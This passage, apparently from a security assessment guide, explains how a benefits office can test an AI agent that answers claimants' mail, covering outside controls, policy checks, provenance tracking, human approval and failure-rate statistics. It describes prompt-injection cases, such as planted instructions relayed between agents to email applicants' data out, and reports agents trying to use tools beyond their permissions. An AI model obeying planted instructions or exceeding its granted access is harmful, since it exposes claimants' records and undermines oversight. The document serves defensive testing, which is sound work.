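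Many questions in the question sets can be answered with just a name. If asked how the system detects hidden instructions, an owner could name a filtering product, and the assessor would learn that a filter exists but not how often it fails. The sample answer on poisoned data does include a test. The owner builds a test set with answers checked by people, compares the model's results with them and investigates the differences. A customer can do this from outside, but would find a backdoor only if the test happened to include its trigger. An assessor could ask for a similar test wherever the expected answer only names a method.

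Kressel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 and refer mostly to chat plugins, so their sets cover some concerns about agents thinly. The Australian addendum helps fill the gaps by calling for limits on what an agent remembers and for how long, defined points where a person must approve an action, tests in adversarial scenarios, and monitoring that also tracks changes in the agent's permissions. It also covers kill switches, rollback to the last known safe state and secure removal of an agent's resources. An assessor could ask staff to switch off the mail agent halfway through a letter, then check whether its credentials still work and whether a half-finished bank request remains in the queue.

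The Digital Transformation Agency also wants auditable reasoning logs that a person can review. These help show where a run went wrong, but they are no more reliable than the agent's own summary of its work, so the office should check them against the harness's record.

### How much evidence is enough

No official document sets a passing score for the benefits office. DoD states that there is no single answer to which cybersecurity criteria are sufficient. The evidence should support a "reasonable acceptance" of the repairs and the residual risk. DoD also advises teams to ask the official what each stage of approval must establish. The office should do this before testing and record the answer. If it sets the limit on misdirected records after seeing how many there were, it will probably choose a limit that the agent meets.

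In March 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found a similar gap in OMB's guidance. The guidance did not make clear how agencies should evaluate and audit AI systems that process sensitive information, according to Collins. Experts on GAO's panel also pointed to a lack of standardized performance metrics.

NIST asked for help with some of these questions in a request for information on agent security. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), in *Securing AI Agent Systems*, counted more than 80 substantive replies, filed in March 2026. Most came from companies and their trade associations, including the model developers Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, cloud and security firms, banks and defence contractors. Researchers from Princeton, MIT and Johns Hopkins also replied, as did California's privacy agency.

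Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks with a profile or overlay for agents instead of creating a new regime. They also repeatedly asked for standard evaluation methods, including how deep an assessment should go. Google wanted benchmarks made for agents. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network wanted a public database of AI vulnerabilities, like the one for ordinary software. Partnership on AI, Splunk and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology considered logging and monitoring standards underdeveloped. Anthropic and Microsoft pointed out that current definitions of a security incident do not fit an agent that causes harm while using authorized access. For example, the mail agent could send a record to the wrong Smith without anyone having broken in.

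Several companies, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, argued that an agent needs at least one enforcement layer that sits outside the model and follows fixed rules. This supports the emphasis on outside controls, though some respondents sell such products. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that whichever agent identity design NIST adopts could give its maker a lasting advantage.

The replies to NIST covered assessment less completely than threats. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam's index, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft answered the question on how to assess an agent's security. Google dealt mainly with threats and security practices, and the index lists no answer from Anthropic to the assessment question. The Princeton researchers said critical infrastructure needs 99.9 to 99.999% reliability and contrasted this with today's agents. At 2,000 letters a day, 99.9% would mean two failures a day, and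 99.999% would mean one every 50 days. Whether the benefits office could tolerate either rate depends on what counts as a failure, since a clumsy sentence is far less serious than a redirected payment.

### What each kind of evidence shows

Documents show what someone decided or promised. A contract can establish that the provider must delete claimants' letters after 30 days, but not that the provider does so. Claims in the office's own documents are easier to check. If the security plan says the mail connector is limited to addresses on file, the assessor can read the connector's settings and test it with an address that isn't on file.

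A vulnerability scan compares software with a list of known flaws. It is good evidence about the harness's code libraries and the machines that run them. A clean scan does not show whether the model picks the right claimant, because the model can pick the wrong one without any listed flaw being present. DoD treats scanning as only one part of risk management and does not accept its AI-specific tools as a replacement for ordinary scanners.

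Benchmark scores come from standard tasks with known answers. They help an office choose between two models and may show that one is plainly unsuited to the work. However, the developer usually ran the benchmark without the office's harness, prompt or case records. An average score also hides how serious each error is, which matters most to the official, since it may count a wrong date and a disclosed record as one error each.

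A red-team report describes what happened when people attacked the system. One successful attack proves that the version they tested had a weakness. If they found nothing, the official needs to know how long they tried, what access they had and which attacks failed, because two days of attempts by people who don't know the harness is weak evidence of safety. A report on the model alone does not cover the office's tools.

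Logs are the best evidence of what the agent did, but they do not mark mistakes. When the agent opens the wrong Smith's record, the log records an ordinary, successful search, and someone has to compare it with the letter to notice the error. The office must also preserve the logs. The US National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* explains that AI material can become a federal record when an agency relies on it in a decision. Some of it may count as an "intermediary" record, which the agency may destroy once the next record exists. The search results behind a bank request could fall into this group, so the office should set a longer retention period for them in its security plan.

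Pilot results come from real letters and real staff, so they can reveal problems that nobody thought to test. They also have a built-in bias, because claimants who opt in may write clearer letters and staff may check a new system with unusual care. A pilot with the payment function off provides no evidence about payments. A pilot may also be too small to reveal rare failures. If a failure happens on average once in 10,000 letters, it is slightly more likely than not to not appear in a pilot of 6,000.

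### The mail agent's evidence list

Suppose the benefits office has spent three months preparing its package and wants to start with replies to general questions. Its list might look like this:

| Evidence | What the office has | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary and connections | Diagram, data flows, agreements with the records and mail divisions | Payments department has not signed its agreement |
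| Model source | Contract, model name and version | No hash or custody record |
| Training background | Provider's system and data cards | No way to check for poisoned data |
| Component list | Complete for the harness | None for the model service |
| Scans | Harness and cloud hosts, with no high or critical flaws open | Provider's servers not covered |
| Tests of outside controls | Connector refused other addresses; records system refused surname searches | Limits on bank requests untested |
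| Tests of the whole agent | 300 old letters, with staff checking each reply | One run per letter; none in Spanish |
| Benchmark scores | Provider's published results | No task resembles benefits mail |
| Red-team report | One week of attacks using planted instructions | Testers used the previous model version |
| Logs | Full inputs, tool requests and outcomes for all tests | No retention period for search results |
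| Pilot results | None yet | Two-month pilot planned, without payments |
| Impact assessment | Draft, with costs and privacy effects | Independent review and signature missing |
| Change records | Every change to prompt, tools and permissions | Provider does not promise notice of model changes |
| Shutdown test | Staff revoked the agent's credentials within four minutes | Nobody checked half-finished letters |

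The office can close many of these gaps itself by repeating the red-team exercise on the current model, adding Spanish letters, running each letter several times and setting a retention period. The plan of action and milestones should list each task with a name and a date. The independent review should come before the pilot unless the chief AI officer has certified the pilot as exempt, and even an exempt pilot would benefit from it. The missing payment agreement and the untested limits on bank requests matter less for now, provided the payment function is off. The assessor should confirm that it is off by trying to file a bank request.

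Other gaps depend on the provider. The office can negotiate for notice of model changes, and it may find another supplier if the provider refuses. It is much less likely to obtain proof from any provider that the training data was clean. A repair date for that gap would have no basis, so the package should list the gap as an unknown, next to the outside controls that would limit the damage if the model behaved badly.

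## Assessing controls enforced outside the model

Nobody has tested the benefits office's limits on bank requests. This gap in its package is easier to close than most because ordinary software enforces the limits, and an assessor can test them with methods that agencies have used for years.

### Examine, interview and test

NIST describes these methods in SP 800-53A, the companion to its control catalogue. The assessor breaks each control into determination statements, which are small claims to check against evidence. For a backup control, one statement is that the agency has set a backup frequency, and another is that it makes backups that often.

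Assessors can gather the evidence by examining, interviewing and testing. Examining means reading documents, settings or code, or watching an activity. Interviewing means questioning the people involved. Testing means running a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. For the mail connector, reading the settings is an examination, and trying an address that isn't on file is a test. An interview might reveal an undocumented emergency override.

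The agency also chooses the depth and coverage of each method, from basic through focused to comprehensive. In testing, depth is how much the assessor knows about the inside of the mechanism. A basic test uses only a description of what the mechanism should do, while a comprehensive test also uses the detailed design and source code. Coverage is how much the assessor tests, from a representative sample to a "sufficiently large" one, for which NIST gives no number.

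The assessor gives each statement one of two findings. "Satisfied" means the result is fully acceptable. "Other than satisfied" means either that something may be wrong or that the assessor couldn't get enough information to tell. The assessor should state in the report which reason applies, because a broken rule needs to be fixed, while a record missing from the model provider may never become available.

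These details are from the 2014 edition, which NIST replaced in January 2022. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), a guide to checking contractors' systems, keeps the same methods and findings.

### Which controls depend on the model

A test is useful only if its result helps predict what will happen next time. If the connector refuses a wrong address today, it should refuse it tomorrow as long as its code and settings are unchanged. The model, however, may refuse a planted instruction on one run and follow it on the next. The security plan should already state whether each control is enforced outside the model or depends on the model's behaviour. The assessor can check this by asking whether the control would still hold if an attacker wrote the model's outputs.

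*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) assumes that the model can't be trusted and has a small, fixed mechanism authorize every action. The paper argues that this protection stays the same however easily the model is fooled, while a guardrail that relies on the model weakens as the model becomes easier to fool. An attacker who can adapt and keep trying will almost certainly get past such a guardrail eventually. Against a sound mechanism, the attacker can succeed only with actions that the rules wrongly allow.

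| The mail agent's control | Kind | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Replies go only to the address on file | Outside | Submit other addresses |
| The harness refuses unlisted tools | Outside | Request an unlisted tool |
| Staff approve bank changes | Outside, but people make mistakes | Plant wrong requests and count approvals |
| The system prompt forbids disclosing records | Model-dependent | Many letters, many runs |
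| An AI filter looks for planted instructions | Model-dependent | Many attacks, many runs |
| The harness allows a bank request only if the model has sorted the letter as "bank change" | Mixed | Test the rule with a script and the sorting with many letters |

The mixed control is easy to mistake for one enforced outside the model, because its rule is ordinary code and will pass every scripted test. But a letter that gets the model to choose "bank change" satisfies the rule, so the security plan should list the control as model-dependent. Model-dependent controls need repeated runs and statistics, while controls enforced outside the model can be checked along the path of a single tool request.

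### Who is asking, and on whose authority

Suppose a claimant called Smith writes to ask for a change of bank account, and the model outputs a request to file the change. The harness must first authenticate the agent to the payment system.

In its August 2026 post on agent identity, NIST warns against giving agents long-lived access keys. Such a key does not prove who is using it, and copies are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends credentials that are short-lived, narrow in scope and valid for only one receiving system. Some protocols also tie a credential to a cryptographic key, so that a thief who copies only the credential cannot use it. The assessor can try the mail agent's credential from another machine, on the wrong system and after it has expired. If all three attempts fail, a request that succeeds very probably came from the office's harness. The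 request may still be bad, because a deceived agent has genuine credentials.

The next check concerns authority. Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure*, describe a system that Microsoft engineers built for agents in a large cloud network. Each request carries an employee's token, the agent's own identity and the context, such as the incident under repair. If *U*, *A* and *C* are the sets of actions that these three allow, the agent may do only what lies in all of them:

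permitted actions = *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *C*

An agent can therefore never exceed the rights of the employee it works for. But the employee needs an active session, which is a problem when an incident happens at night.

The mail agent does not act on behalf of an employee, so its permission to access one record has to come from the harness. The harness could issue a permit for one claim when each letter arrives. Ordinary code should select the claim by matching the claim number and date of birth against the records, because if the model selected it, the permit would depend on the model's output. To test the permit, the assessor requests another claimant's record from inside the run that handles Smith's letter. A refusal shows that the run cannot access other claims, though the letter may still come from someone pretending to be Smith.

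### The policy check

Malik and colleagues' system checks every tool request in a fixed order:

1. Are the employee's token and the agent's identity valid?
2. Does the requester belong to a group with access to the platform?
3. May it use this tool?
4. May it use this function of the tool?
5. Are the values in the request allowed?
6. Does the request fit the context, such as an open incident or a time window?

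Failing any check stops the request. For Smith's letter, the tool is the payment form and the permitted function is filing a request, not approving one. The claim number must match the permit, and the run must not have already filed a request. The assessor should test each rule with one request that just meets it and one that just breaks it.

Malik and colleagues recorded no unauthorized writes over eight months in a system with more than 20 agents and about 450 agent operations a day. The system detected 47 attempts to gain extra privileges and blocked them all. Each check added an average of 3.2 milliseconds, and the system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations. The absence of unauthorized writes is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the design bars agents from changing network devices and leaves such changes to fixed workflows that people have written and reviewed. The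 system's builders also took the measurements themselves, and nobody can count attempts that went unnoticed. Still, agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope, which is a good argument for denying access by default.

If the mail agent made three tool requests per letter, the same rate of false refusals would stop 18 legitimate requests a day. The office could send the affected letters to staff.

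Passing these tests shows that the software follows its rules, but the rules may be wrong. A sample policy in the same paper blocks changes to any environment whose name begins with "prod-", so it would allow changes to one called "production-east". The assessor should look for such gaps when reading the rules, and a list of allowed names is safer than a list of forbidden ones. Malik and colleagues note that pattern matching can't express every restriction and that their approach assumes tool teams know enough about security to write correct policies. The more than 20 leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities. Some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

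### Tracking where data came from

A policy check may pass a request containing an address that came from a planted instruction. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks where each value came from. One model writes a short program for the task. It sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, so an instruction planted in untrusted text cannot add a step to the program. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, such as a name, which a planted instruction can still corrupt. Ordinary software then runs the program, labels every value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call.

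*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program starts. The software maps every path the program could take and tests each one against rules. One rule forbids a payment if the recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. Another requires approval before a security team's agent cuts a computer off from the network. The software treats a loop as if it could repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

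The best recent measurements come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 949 tasks containing planted instructions on each of five models, in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately. Results without CaMeL varied widely between models, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark.

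In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had put untrusted text into its instructions to another, and the second agent treated the whole message as trusted. In a demonstration, an instruction hidden in a database of job applicants passed between agents this way and made the last one email the applicants' data to an outsider. When the researchers sent instructions and data through separate channels, no attack succeeded on any model. If the benefits office splits the mail agent in two, the part that reads the letter should therefore never pass on a free-text summary.

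On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL's protection reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The separate channels reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because the program was fixed before the data was read, so it could not add a step that turned out to be necessary. Other designs can reduce completion less on suitable tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a rule that blocks an email once untrusted text and sensitive data have both entered the agent's context. All the benign tasks still succeeded, although each configuration had only five trials.

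None of these designs fits the mail agent without changes. The rule on mixing untrusted text and sensitive data would block every reply about a claimant's case, because the agent has read both a stranger's letter and a case record. CaMeL assumes a trusted user, but the office has only the letter. The office could write the program for each type of letter, but the letter would still influence which program ran. A new account number always comes from the letter, so Nikolaou and colleagues' payment rule would block every change unless someone could approve it. Tracking works much better for the reply address, which should always come from the case record.

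To test the tracking, an assessor can put a made-up address in a letter and follow its label as the software copies, shortens and passes on the text. Labels can also go missing when the letter affects a choice without its text being copied. For example, a program might start with one address and switch to another if the letter mentions a move. If the letter mentions no move, the first address keeps its "trusted" label, even though the choice to keep that address depended on the letter. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's software misses some cases of this kind and that their extension inherits the flaw. They also ran all their tests without policies on the values, so the results show how well separating plans from data works but give little evidence about the label checks.

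### Approval by a person

The software that holds Smith's request until someone approves it is a control outside the model, and a script can test it. The approver's judgement is also a control, but it sometimes fails. The office has to measure how often its trained staff approve a wrong bank change filed by an agent, because there seems to be no published figure it could use.

Staff approve about 100 changes a day. The office could add five wrong requests a day for 40 days, using dummy claimants so that no real payment moves. Suppose staff approve 8 of these 200 (4%). If the agent files one wrong request a day, staff would let one through about every 25 days. That estimate assumes the agent's mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones. It will be too optimistic if a well-forged letter causes the agent's mistake and also deceives the approver. The office should also count how many good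 requests staff reject, because those claimants may miss a payment.

The measurement should include busy days, when staff are most likely to approve by reflex. An attacker can create the same conditions by flooding the queue. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* argues that human approval helps only behind a fixed policy check, and proposes a fixed limit on the number of approval requests. A limit on the whole queue would let the attacker crowd out genuine claimants, so the office would do better with a limit per claim.

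The design of the approval screen also matters. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of defences, lists three design choices: which actions need approval, how the system alerts the person, and whether one approval covers later requests. For bank details, each approval should cover one change. The survey also mentions software that learns a user's habits and predicts their decisions to ask less often, but for bank changes this would replace the approver with another model. The screen should show the letter beside the case record and leave out the agent's summary, because a planted instruction could have shaped it. NIST points out that agents can use requests for human input to obtain passwords, so the assessor can check that the approval screen accepts only "yes" or "no" and a reason.

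### Carrying out the request and recording it

After approval, the connector must send exactly what the person saw. The assessor approves a test request, changes one digit of the account number before the payment system receives it, and checks that the system refuses the altered request. A refusal shows that the approval is tied to the specific request the person approved.

The assessor also has to look for ways around the connector. An old firewall rule may let the harness's server reach the whole internet, even though the office believes it can reach only the services on its boundary diagram. The assessor could find this error by trying to connect to an outside address from the server, but not by reading the diagram. If the connection fails, the test shows only that the routes tried were blocked that day.

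Finally, the harness records the request. The assessor compares the harness's log with the payment system's, checks that refused requests appear too, and tries to delete an entry using the agent's account. If the records match and the deletion fails, investigators can rely on the log for the kinds of request tested.

### A worked test of the bank-details control

The office claims that no model output can change payment details without approval. An assessor can adapt the format that Ross and Pillitteri use for limits on privileged accounts and determine whether:

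- the agent's account can file a bank request but cannot approve it or carry it out
- the payment system changes bank details only when it holds a valid approval for the same claim and account number
- only named staff, using their own accounts, can create an approval.

The assessor examines the account permissions, the connector's code and the payment system's settings, and interviews the people who can change them. The assessor should also ask the approvers how they correct mistakes.

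The test has to deal with the words "no model output", since nobody can try every text a model might write. The connector makes the problem manageable. It accepts only a claim number and an account number in a set format and refuses everything else, so all possible outputs reduce to a few kinds of request. The assessor can replace the model with a script that sends each kind. NIST warns that assessments can disrupt live systems, so most of this should happen on a copy of the payment system with the same settings. Suppose the results are as follows:

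| What the script tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Carry out a request that nobody has approved | Refused |
| Approve a request with the agent's own account | Refused |
| Use an approval that belongs to another claim | Refused |
| Use an old approval a second time | Refused |
| Send two requests at the same moment with one approval | Only the approved request goes through |
| Add extra fields or free text | Refused |
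| Contact the payment system directly, without the harness | Refused |
| Change an account number with the "correct a typing error" function | Accepted |

Clerks use the correction function to fix a wrong digit without going through the queue again, and the agent's account had mistakenly been given the same right. The assessor marks the second statement "other than satisfied", and also the first, because the agent can carry out a change. The office removes the right, and the assessor repeats every test in the table because the fix may have affected something else. The assessor then runs a few letters through the real model and harness. The assessor also tries one unapproved change to a dummy claim on the live system, in case its settings differ from the copy's.

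If everything passes, the office has strong evidence for its claim. The scripted tests did not involve the model, so replacing it would not in itself invalidate the result, but adding a function to the payment form could.

The control still does not stop a fraudster who knows Smith's claim number and date of birth and writes a convincing letter. The permit, the policy check and the connector would all work correctly, and a member of staff might approve the change. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* argues that most of the attacks a sound mechanism lets through are manipulation within the rules. The office could have staff call the claimant on the number already on file before approving a change.

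NIST allows an assessor to group controls that serve one purpose as a "capability" and judge them together. To test payment controls, the assessor could send in a forged letter about a dummy claimant and see whether anyone phones to verify it.

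## Measuring controls whose results vary from run to run

The mail agent's system prompt, unlike the payment connector's rules, can work on one run and fail on the next. Suppose the prompt forbids the agent to reveal anything about other people in a claimant's record, such as the new address of a former partner who left to escape abuse. The address is in the correct record and the reply goes to the correct claimant, so the outside controls do not help, and whether the reply contains the address depends on the model.

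The assessor writes a letter in which a dummy claimant called Smith asks where his former partner lives. The assessor runs the agent once, and it refuses to say. An agent that revealed the address in half its runs would pass this test half the time, and one that revealed it in 19 runs out of 20 would still pass one time in 20. The assessor therefore needs to estimate the control's failure rate, which is the share of runs under stated conditions in which it fails, and how wrong that estimate could be.

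### What to settle before the first run

The office has to define a failure clearly enough that two people would mark the same reply the same way. Here, a run could count as a failure if the reply contains any fact about another person that was not in the claimant's letter. The office would record clumsy or unhelpful replies separately.

A score is hard to use if it counts both harmful and unhelpful results as failures. In 2025, AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Britain and seven other members of an international network jointly tested two agents (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Some tasks combined an ordinary request with a planted instruction, and an agent failed if it carried out the instruction or refused the request. Across all tasks, one agent passed an average of 46% and the other 23%. These averages don't show how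 often either agent did harm, partly because the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

The office must also choose the population, meaning all the letters and records to which the result should apply. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. An authorizing official needs the generalized figure because the office will receive new letters, not the 300 old ones it tested. This figure is less certain, since a different 300 letters would have given a somewhat different result. On one public benchmark, some pairs of models could differ clearly on the fixed questions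 without differing clearly on the wider population.

The result applies to the population only if the office draws its letters at random. It could draw them from all of last year's mail, including letters in Spanish, instead of letting staff pick typical examples. It should also exclude letters that engineers used to refine the system prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which ran the joint exercise, published guidance for outside testers in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance lists reusing tuning data in the final test among the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final test, but adds that absolute numbers matter more. If an office had 1,000 old letters, that split would leave at most 300 for the final test, so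 it would do better to reverse the proportions.

Finally, the office needs to set the acceptable failure rate, the number of runs and the consequences of a failure before testing. Otherwise it could keep testing until it gets a clean batch. An agent that fails in 1% of runs will complete a batch of 300 without a failure about 5% of the time. If the office tries ten batches, the chance that at least one is clean rises to about 40%. The Network considers it best practice to document and approve the experiments before starting. If the office repairs the agent after a failure, the failure should stay in the report, and the count should start again with new letters.

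### How much a clean result proves

Let *p* be the failure rate. One run succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is exactly 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the failure rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures in this many runs would be less than 5%. Statisticians call this limit a one-sided 95% bound, because it limits the rate only from above. For more than about 30 runs, it is close to 3 divided by the number of runs.

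| Independent runs without a failure | Upper confidence bound | Failures a day at 2,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1,900 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 190 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 0.2, or one every five days |

The office's package includes a test of 300 old letters with one run each. Even if none of the replies had disclosed anything, a test of this size could not distinguish zero disclosures a day from 20. An official could hardly accept 20 a day and might well refuse two. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes 2,995 runs without a disclosure, and if a member of staff needs five minutes to check each reply, the checking takes about 250 hours.

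An average failure rate without an upper bound is misleading when failures are few. One failure in 300 runs gives an average of 0.33%, or about seven a day, but the upper bound is 1.6%, or about 31 a day. The assessment report should give both figures and the number of runs.

The office also needs to consider the chance that a good agent will fail the test. If the limit is 0.1% and the agent's true failure rate is 0.01%, the agent has only a 74% chance of getting through 2,995 runs without a failure. If the office allows one failure but raises the number of runs to 4,742, a pass still shows a rate below 0.1%, and the same agent's chance of passing rises to 92%. The Network recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, for choosing the number of test items. The office has to do it before testing, because it cannot decide to allow one failure after seeing one.

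### Ten runs of one letter are not ten letters

The formula assumes independent runs. An assessor with 100 letters might run each one ten times and count 1,000 runs, but runs of the same letter tend to turn out alike. The agent may reveal the former partner's address almost every time if a record mentions it beside the date of the next payment, yet never do so with another record. After a few runs of a letter, further runs add little information about how the agent handles the rest of the mail.

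Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs of the same letter are no more alike than runs of different letters, and 1 if every run of a letter gives the same result. With *T* letters and *m* runs of each, the test carries the information of roughly this many independent runs:

*T* × *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

For 100 letters, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. The table shows other ways to divide 1,000 runs at the same correlation, assuming that no run fails.

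| Letters | Runs of each | Equivalent independent runs | Approximate upper bound | Failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 1.6% | 33 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 | 0.9% | 18 |
| 500 | 2 | 667 | 0.4% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 6 |

No matter how many times the office ran the 100 letters, it would never get the equivalent of more than 200 independent runs. The bounds are approximate because the formula describes the precision of an average and is less exact for a clean series.

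A clean test also gives no information about the correlation, since every letter has the same result. The 0.5 is an assumption, which the office could base on results from an earlier version of the agent that did fail. If it has no such data, the cautious choice is to count letters instead of runs. For 100 clean letters, the bound is then 3%, or 59 failures a day.

Repeats are still useful for finding faults. If the agent reveals the address in 30% of runs of a particular letter, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the problem, but five runs have only a 17% chance. Repeats also take less work than new letters, which each need a dummy record and an expected answer. An office could run a few hundred letters five times each while improving the agent, then run thousands of new letters once each for the final bound.

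The joint exercise tested the effect of repeated attempts, though it measured hacking ability and not a control. Two models attempted 79 hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Intercode ten times each. One model had a mix of successes and failures on 57% of the puzzles, and the other did on 49%. Seah and colleagues found that the uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The formula gives a similar result. At a correlation of 0.5, five attempts at each puzzle are equivalent to 132 independent runs, and ten attempts to only 144.

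The correlation can differ greatly between kinds of task. Keller and colleagues used a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and separates variation between questions from variation between runs of the same question. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on questions about reading small tables and on questions about spotting invalid arguments. Compared with the argument questions, results on the table questions varied less from run to run and more from one question to another. Repeats would therefore add less to a test made of table questions. The mixed model can give narrower intervals than a plain average, but it relies on more assumptions about the data.

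A simpler method works when a test has produced some failures. *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), from the job-search company Indeed, recommends running each input several times and then resampling the inputs. For the mail agent, a program would draw 100 letters at random from the 100 tested, allowing repeats, and compute the failure rate for that draw. It would repeat this thousands of times and use the rate that 95% of the draws stay below as the upper bound. Each letter drawn keeps all its runs, so the method accounts for the similarity between runs of the same letter. The method fails when the test produced no failures, because every draw then has a failure rate of zero and the upper bound is zero too.

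Different letters can also be too similar. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 scenarios in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*. People wrote 112 of the scenarios, and a language model generated the rest from those examples and a set of specifications. If the generated scenarios closely resemble the examples, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent scenarios would. Likewise, a benefits office that has a language model turn 50 real letters into 3,000 test letters should not treat them as 3,000 independent cases.

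### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Evaluators summarize repeated runs in two ways that can give opposite impressions. The measure *pass@k* is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries, and *pass^k* is the chance that it succeeds in all of them. An agent that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, but less than a 0.01% chance of succeeding in all eight.

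Measuring whether at least one attempt succeeds makes sense for a programmer who can try several pieces of code and keep the one that works. The mail agent's first reply goes straight to the claimant, so its controls have to work every time. If a control works in 95% of runs, the chance that it works eight times in a row is 0.95⁸, or 66%. Even at 99.9%, an office handling 2,000 letters a day would have a day without a failure only about once a week.

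The 66% figure is correct only if the control works equally well on every letter. Another control might always work on 95% of letters and always fail on the other 5%. Its average success rate is also 95%, but its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same letter averages 95% rather than 66%, because repeating a letter never changes the result. The office could fix this second control much more easily. Once it knows which letters cause the failures, the harness can send them to staff. That wouldn't work for the first control, which can fail on any letter.

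Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a score for this difference. The score is the average of (2*s* − 1)² over all tasks, where *s* is a task's observed success rate. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. With few runs the score is somewhat too high. For a task that succeeds at random half the time, the expected score after five runs is 0.2 instead of 0, because the observed rate usually differs from one half by chance.

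The same researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran every task five times and set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. Consistency was low across all models, and agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. The study's measure of overall reliability combines consistency, resistance to disturbances and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. It improved only slightly over that period, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An office therefore cannot assume that upgrading to a more capable model will make its agent more consistent.

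They also rephrased each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning. The rephrasing affected some models much more than others, although most handled technical faults, such as a tool timing out, well. Sensitivity to wording is a concern for a benefits office, where claimants word the same question differently, and is another reason to spend the test budget on new letters.

Lowering the temperature may not help. In the joint exercise, a Korean team tried eleven temperature settings from 0 to 1, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference in how safely one agent behaved. On the hacking puzzles, one of the two models solved fewer tasks at high temperatures and the other was hardly affected. The assessor should test the mail agent at the temperature it will use in service.

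### When the grader makes mistakes

Ordinary code can do part of the work of marking thousands of replies. The assessor could put an invented telephone number in each dummy record and have a script search the replies for it. But a reply might mention that the former partner "has moved in with her sister", which gives away her whereabouts without containing anything the script searches for. Evaluators often use a second language model as the grader to catch such cases.

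AI graders can often be wrong. In the leaks and fraud part of the joint exercise, two AI graders and human annotators marked the same records of agents' work. Depending on the language, one grader disagreed with the annotators in 15 to 36% of cases and the other in 23 to 41%. The graders were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators counted this as a failure, but a grader sometimes counted it as a pass because the agent had not finished. The annotators also disagreed with one another about borderline cases, so their marks are an imperfect standard.

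The assessor can correct for these errors if two properties of the grader are known. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable runs that it passes. The flags are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

observed rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true failure rate *p* gives:

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

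Suppose the grader flags 3% of runs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true failure rate is then 0.01 / 0.78, or about 1.3%. In 10,000 runs there would be about 128 real failures. The grader would flag about 103 of them and miss 25 or 26. It would also flag about 197 acceptable replies, so nearly two-thirds of its 300 flags would be false alarms.

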